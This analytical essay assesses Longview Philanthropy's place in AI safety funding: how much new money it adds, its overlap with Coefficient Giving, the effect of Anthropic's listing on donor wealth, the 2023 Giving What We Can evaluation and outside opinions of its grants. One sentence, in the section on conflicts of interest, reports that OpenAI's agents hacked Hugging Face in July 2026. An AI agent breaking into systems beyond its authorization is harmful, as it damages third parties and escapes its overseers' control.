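How much new money Longview brings to AI safety depends on how much its donors would have given to the field anyway. Suppose Longview directs $60 million in a year. If donors would have given a quarter of that to AI safety anyway, Longview adds $45 million, or about 13% of Coefficient's $351 million in 2025. If they would have given three quarters, it adds $15 million, or about 4%. Longview has not published an estimate of this share, and a donor asked afterward might not know.

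The best evidence that Longview Philanthropy brings in new philanthropists is that it connected three donors with the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and all three signed. Some may already have been inclined to sign, and the pledge lets them give to any cause, so this does not show how much AI safety gained.

Money that the field would have received anyway can still make a grantee less dependent on Coefficient. A think tank that wants a second large donor benefits whether or not that donor is new to AI safety. The benefit is smaller if the think tank needs a particular kind of donor and the money comes through one of Longview's pooled funds, because the donor's identity is less visible than it would be with a direct gift.

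Longview looks most independent in its choice of projects. Coefficient was not a named partner in its calls on digital sentience and extreme power concentration. Longview also said that its AI team supported underfunded areas, such as US policy advocacy, in 2025. Advocacy was among the uses of its Frontier AI Fund, and by 2026 Longview had made US AI policy one of its main priorities.

Longview's grantmaking still overlaps considerably with Coefficient's. Both have supported MATS and RAND. Longview's other 2025 call was for work on hardware-enabled mechanisms, and Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had already paid RAND and another think tank to study ways of enforcing rules on AI chips. Shared grants are weak evidence of separate judgment, though it can be sensible for both funders to back a strong organization.

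US policy advocacy would be a better test of whether Longview has reduced this dependence, but the grantees aren't public. Open Philanthropy identified funding for conservative groups as a gap in Good Ventures' giving, which Longview could fill with its own donors. Coefficient has also moved further into policy, recently hiring Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Longview has also tried to be useful by moving quickly and supporting new organizations, but Coefficient has improved at both. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. It also has a new program, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders. Longview's distinct contribution therefore depends increasingly on its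 donors and on the subjects Coefficient doesn't fund.

### What the Anthropic listing changes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a record value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Weinberg writes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, and that it reported the resulting cost to prospective investors as a non-cash expense.

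Most of this money will take time to arrive. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges do not appear to be legally binding, and the share price may fall before they give. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the listing. That sum went to the company and is not charitable money.

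AI safety won't receive all of the giving, since charities working on poverty and animal welfare also hope for a share. But even a small fraction would greatly increase the field's funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. One percent of that is $370 million, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025.

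New donors on this scale would need a lot of advice. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world were making AI safety grants. If 50 people handle $1 billion a year, each handles an average of $20 million. At that rate, another $370 million would require 18 or 19 more grantmakers, nearly twice the number of people on Longview's ten-person AI team. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient, also says a shortage of advisers is holding up most of the tens of billions of dollars that philanthropists hope to spend on AI safety and governance. Recruiters have an incentive to stress a shortage, but Longview's rapid hiring suggests that it sees one too.

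This is probably Longview's best opportunity to make the field less dependent on Coefficient. Decisions could stay concentrated even with many new donors if they all took the same advice. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) described Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and a likely main vehicle for the new giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and he has said elsewhere that he does not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Coefficient was already advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors in 2025, and it also refers donors to Longview's funds. Longview offers a second opinion to donors who would otherwise have followed Coefficient's advice, which could reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient even if total giving stays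 the same.

The listing also ties the field more closely to one industry. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argued that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies was coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink to $56 billion, and several other funders might have to cut back at the same time. The need for safety work might also shrink if stalled AI progress caused the fall, but it might not if the cause were high borrowing costs.

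Conflicts of interest may be a bigger problem than falling share prices. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. One of the two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyze the breach was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient has long supported. Berger said such groups would clearly not exist without philanthropy. They may find it harder to criticize AI companies if most of their donors own shares in those companies. Longview could reduce that risk by recruiting donors who made their money in other industries, but if most of its growth comes from AI company employees, it will add funders without making the field much less dependent on AI wealth.

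## How much did its grants and advice matter, in the judgment of outsiders?

Outsiders who have examined Longview's grantmaking mostly think well of it, but few have seen much of the evidence. The only detailed outside evaluation that has been published is Giving What We Can's from November 2023, before most of Longview's growth. It focused more on how Longview chose its grants than on what they achieved. The best evidence on Longview's advice concerns a single donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, whom Longview helped choose a cause in 2019 or earlier.

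### The 2023 evaluation

Giving What We Can assesses charity evaluators rather than charities, then decides whose recommendations to pass on to donors. While planning its first round of assessments, it asked 16 fundraising organizations which new evaluators they would consider relying on after a favorable review. Six named Longview, second only to the Happier Lives Institute, so Longview already had a good reputation among charity fundraisers.

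Townsend's *Evaluation report* (2023) dealt mainly with the Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview's public fund at the time. Townsend expected donations to the fund to free up money for Longview's other grants, so he reviewed some of those too.

Giving What We Can spent only about ten researcher-days evaluating each organization in the round, or one week for two people, including planning and internal discussion. Longview shared its internal grantmaking guide, its questionnaires for grantees and an annotated list of its advisers. The researchers saw almost the full case for several of the fund's grants. For the rest, they read what Longview had told donors, which generally covered fewer considerations. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations.

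The researchers were impressed. Longview's network of experts was larger than they had expected, and its staff actively used it to find projects. The researchers saw a list of projects Longview had helped develop, and one case in which it was heavily involved in funding the creation of a new organization. Townsend could not name the organization, but the case is the best outside support for Longview's claim that it helps start organizations.

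The researchers also liked how Longview weighed evidence. Staff identified the most important considerations, set out the case against a grant and explained why the case for it was stronger. They then roughly ranked the available grants and funded the highest-ranked first, though they could also save the money or pass a project to another funder.

Longview also considered whether someone else would fund a project. Townsend was confident that it coordinated with other funders because he saw references to joint decisions about grant sizes and to exchanges of internal reasoning, though he had not checked any example in detail. He saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then not funded, so he could judge the arguments for approved grants but not whether Longview had turned down better projects.

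### Two grants in detail

Townsend described two grants at length without naming the recipients. The first came from the Emerging Challenges Fund, after another funder referred the project to Longview. Longview consulted two independent advisers, whom Townsend considered among the best qualified for the job, and asked the previous funder why it believed in the work. It also checked references for the people involved. Part of the money depended on how the project performed in its first year.

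The researchers found no significant gaps in Longview's reasoning on this grant. But the project was technical, and they had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises, so they couldn't confirm that the argument was right.

The second grant was several years old and went to an organization the researchers knew, so they could check more of it. Longview had disclosed possible conflicts of interest, reviewed the organization's own study of its impact and considered why the organization might not repeat its past success. Because several funders wanted to support the organization, each might have held back in the hope that another would pay. Longview had calculated its contribution in a way meant to avoid this. Townsend thought Longview's account of the people involved was a little one-sided because it contained no negative points.

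Longview had also forecast how the organization would do on key measures but had not comprehensively checked those forecasts. The researchers therefore compared them with public information and found that the organization had met or exceeded them.

That is the only published outside check of Longview's predictions against results, and it is encouraging. But it covers a single case, and other funders were ready to support the same organization, so it is better evidence that Longview can recognize a strong grantee than that the grantee needed Longview's support.

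### What the evaluators criticized

Some of Longview's investigations were much less thorough than these two. At least one barely covered how large the grant should be. The written reasoning varied a lot in length, though it was sensibly longer for larger grants in most cases. Forecasts were optional, and Longview told the researchers that it checked them only when renewing a grant. It therefore doesn't check forecasts for the grants it chooses not to renew, which probably include many of its failures.

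Longview also had no common measure of how much good a grant would do and no fixed bar for funding. Several other evaluators in the round had both, including the Long-Term Future Fund, another public fund for reducing catastrophic risks. Longview replied that it made few enough grants to compare them directly, and that keeping a formal bar would take time from finding and investigating projects. Townsend accepted this and noted that Longview would consider changing its approach if it made many more grants.

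Longview had more than 50 projects in 2025. With a larger team, it is harder for everyone to remember how proposals compare. Longview requires two staff members to regard a grant as exceptional, but this does not fully solve the problem because different pairs may have different standards.

The fund's public reports also drew criticism for leaving out the possible downsides of grants, which Longview's internal documents almost always discussed. Giving What We Can took most of the blame because it had written the reports with Longview's help. The Long-Term Future Fund published less about its grants, but what it published was more even-handed.

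### How far to trust the evaluation

Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in evaluating the fund. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it and managed its communications until partway through the evaluation. It and Longview also belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. Townsend disclosed all this prominently. He sought outside comments only once he had a draft, from two people at Founders Pledge and one at Effective Giving.

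The researchers, Townsend and his colleague Sjir Hoeijmakers, also lacked deep knowledge of the whole field, though they had some experience of grantmaking in it. Even specialists often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and there are few agreed measures of success. Townsend called the result a "minimum-viable-product" version of such an evaluation.

Giving What We Can recommended the fund partly because it knew of no clearly better option, though it had not yet examined Founders Pledge's competing fund.

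The decision still led Giving What We Can to begin sending half of its own Risks and Resilience Fund to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. The payments listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* total roughly $1.1 million between early 2024 and June 2026, equal to nearly a third of everything the Emerging Challenges Fund had granted by the time it closed.

### Why a fungible grant can still do good

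When Longview and Giving What We Can launched the fund, they warned donors that many of its grants would be fungible. Someone who gave to help a particular laboratory might in effect pay for the next project on Open Philanthropy's list.

A donation that displaces another funder's money is wasted only if that funder's next project is worthless. Suppose a fund's grants do *g* units of good per dollar, a share *d* of them displaces other funders' money, and those funders' next projects do *n* units per dollar. A dollar given to the fund then does (1 − *d*) × *g* + *d* × *n* units of good.

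As an invented example, suppose 80% of one fund's money displaces other funding, its grants do 10 units of good per dollar, and the displaced money goes to projects that do 7. A dollar to that fund then does 2 + 5.6 = 7.6 units of good. Suppose only 20% of a second fund's money displaces other funding, but its grants do 7 units per dollar. A dollar to the second fund does 7 units, so the first fund is slightly better even though more of its money displaces other funding. If the second fund's grants did 9 units per dollar instead, a dollar to it would do 8.6 units, and it would be the better fund.

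The answer also depends on the donor's values. Someone who sees no value in the other funders' next projects would count only 2 units from the first fund. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) therefore advised people that they might not want to give if they disagreed with Open Philanthropy or with Longview's other work.

They had other replies to the worry about fungibility. Some grantees would rather have many small donors than one foundation, so the fund could support those grantees and leave more obscure work to the big funders. More money overall would also let funders lower their bar for grants. They cited the 2022 round of the Future Fund, another funder in the field, which accepted only 4% of applications, as evidence that good projects were going unfunded. This is weak evidence, because many of the applications may have been poor. They also hoped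 that the fund would grow enough to do its own research and find projects that nobody else would support. The fund closed after four years without getting close to that size, although its quick grants for work on the EU's Code of Practice may have come close to the idea.

The argument may not hold for individual donors, who might keep the freed money instead of spending it on something else, as a foundation with a set budget would. This matters because the fund could displace gifts from the major donors Longview advises as well as grants from Open Philanthropy.

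Townsend thought the Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to support work that other funders would otherwise have paid for. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants to individuals and new projects, which often had no other funder to turn to. Longview made fewer, larger grants, usually to established organizations, and its processes were better run. But better processes do not guarantee better grants, and a project that no other funder would support may not be worth funding.

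The researchers could not justify ranking one fund above the other, so they recommended both and split the money equally. A ranking would have required comparing, for example, a young AI researcher's stipend with a workshop on nuclear escalation, with no agreed measure for either. Townsend had suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants were better value, but he dropped that view after studying both funds.

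### Later checks

Giving What We Can never repeated its evaluation of the Emerging Challenges Fund. Its 2025 round covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed the fund among the next priorities, but Longview closed it before another evaluation took place.

In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible evaluators of work on catastrophic risks, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready to be assessed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* set December as the target for the assessment's results. A favorable verdict would carry some weight, because in 2025 Giving What We Can decided not to rely on another evaluator, the Happier Lives Institute, a decision it called unusually difficult. But a study of the nuclear fund would reveal little about the AI grants that now make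 up most of Longview's work.

### Other outside judgments

Open Philanthropy's repeated funding of Longview is probably the most significant other endorsement, since Open Philanthropy worked in the same field. Its staff were also positive about the plan for the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022. However, Open Philanthropy wanted more donors in the field, and Longview recruited them. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have funded that recruitment even if it thought Longview chose grants only fairly well.

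Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* praised the nuclear consortium that Founders Pledge and Longview helped to found, saying it allowed larger grants than any one funder could make alone. This was Founders Pledge's assessment of its own project, and the first round does not really support it. The 12 awards averaged about $453,000, while the Carnegie Corporation alone had committed up to $4 million. The consortium's shared search for projects is a more plausible benefit.

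Grantees have said little in public beyond expressing thanks. The Council on Strategic Risks and Rethink Priorities both left friendly comments under Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund December 2022 grants report* (2022), but organizations rarely criticize a funder whose support they hope to receive again.

People deciding where to give have made more useful comments. In *What would you do if you had half a million dollars?*, Patrick Brinich-Langlois (2021), who had won a donor lottery that let him allocate $500,000, compared Longview with the Long-Term Future Fund. He noted that Longview investigated fewer grants in more depth but shared its reasoning only with its donors and other grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund worked faster and published its evaluations. Donors considering Longview's private funds today face the same trade-off.

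When the Emerging Challenges Fund launched, a forum commenter, Nuño Sempere, questioned whether its managers had much background in AI or biosecurity. Townsend answered that they would rely heavily on outside experts and other funders in those areas. The criticism was fair then but applies much less to AI now that Longview has a team of ten in that area. Sempere also suspected that the best projects might be too obscure for a fund that had to explain its grants to ordinary donors. Another commenter, Linch, replied that skilled grantmakers could pass such projects to other funders, which Sempere agreed was a good point.

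### The exchange over the two private funds

In a November 2025 comment on Longview Philanthropy's appeal for donations, Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the Frontier AI Fund, which he expected to support AI safety charities that could do a lot of good with extra money. He did not endorse the Digital Sentience Fund, though he held that view weakly and said he had not looked into the fund closely. He expected it to pay for a mix of digital sentience research and unfocused field-building. He thought it should instead start with the long-term future it wanted and work backward to what would help achieve it.

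Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied the next day that this was his goal too. But the work would need researchers, engineers and lawyers who did not yet exist in large numbers, so someone had to train them first. He gave a rough breakdown of recent spending, including donations he had advised on:

| Use | Share of spending | Part of this on the role of AI minds in society |
|---|---|---|
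| Building the field | About 50% | Perhaps 10% |
| Research | 40% | Perhaps 25% |
| Work aimed at AI companies | A bit more than 10% | Not given |
| Communications, policy preparation and other work | 10% | Not given |

The shares are approximate, since they add up to slightly more than 110%. He most wanted to expand work aimed at AI companies and work on the role of AI minds in society. By his figures, the two together made up only about a quarter of spending, with work on AI minds at about 15% (a tenth of 50% plus a quarter of 40%).

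Stein-Perlman was "somewhat glad" to hear this but still thought that building the field was worth almost nothing. He expected it to attract people who would ask whether today's AI systems are conscious and never consider the far future. Another commenter, Derek Shiller, disagreed, arguing that politics would largely determine which digital minds people build in large numbers, and that the best preparation was a research community with a good reputation and working relationships with the people involved.

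Stein-Perlman later added that he knew of no great opportunities that Freitas-Groff was failing to fund. So they disagreed mainly about what a young field needs, and much less about how well Longview picks projects. Stein-Perlman cited no particular grant in either his favorable or his unfavorable verdict. His endorsement of the Frontier AI Fund is therefore a prediction, and outsiders have little other evidence for judging the fund because its reports are private.

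### Did the advice change what donors did?

Longview has published almost nothing about what its donors would have done without its advice. Delo's case offers the most evidence. According to Open Philanthropy, Longview, then called Effective Giving UK, was his first contact in the effective altruism community. It helped him identify the long-term future as his top priority, then found and assessed projects for him. It also started his partnership with Open Philanthropy.

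Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, joined the Giving Pledge in 2019. May (2019) reported in *Britain’s youngest self-made billionaire joins the Giving Pledge* that he promised most of his wealth to protecting the long-term future and was the first signatory to focus exclusively on it.

This is specific evidence from an organization that knew the people involved, and it suggests that Longview influenced Delo's choice of cause, which matters more than influencing a single grant. But Open Philanthropy had an interest in the partnership, and May credited the philosopher William MacAskill and the effective altruism movement with inspiring Delo, who might have reached the same conclusion without an adviser. Delo (2019) also left himself room to change course, promising in his pledge letter to stay "curious and open minded" about what might be best in later years. None of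 these accounts gives the amount he went on to donate. Longview's advice also brought Delo, a new donor, closer to the field's largest funder, which may have improved his giving but did little to spread funding decisions more widely.

Longview says it introduced three Giving Pledge signatories, but they are harder to use as evidence because it does not name them. Delo would fit the description, but neither he nor Longview has confirmed that he is one of the three. Longview is well placed to make such introductions because Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's relationship lead, sits on its advisory board.

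The testimonials on Longview Philanthropy's website, which Longview chose, provide little evidence of how much its grants and advice mattered. Andy Weber, a former American defense official, praises its "high impact" without giving an example. The philosopher Toby Ord and the journalist Michael Specter commend its concern for the future and its warnings about pandemics. Only Stacey Kline, a chief executive, describes learning from Longview, and she mentions the bright people and the hard thinking but doesn't mention giving differently as a result.

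Longview could produce better evidence fairly easily. It already writes down predictions before it recommends a grant, and it could also ask new donors to write down how much they expect to give, and to what, before it starts advising them.
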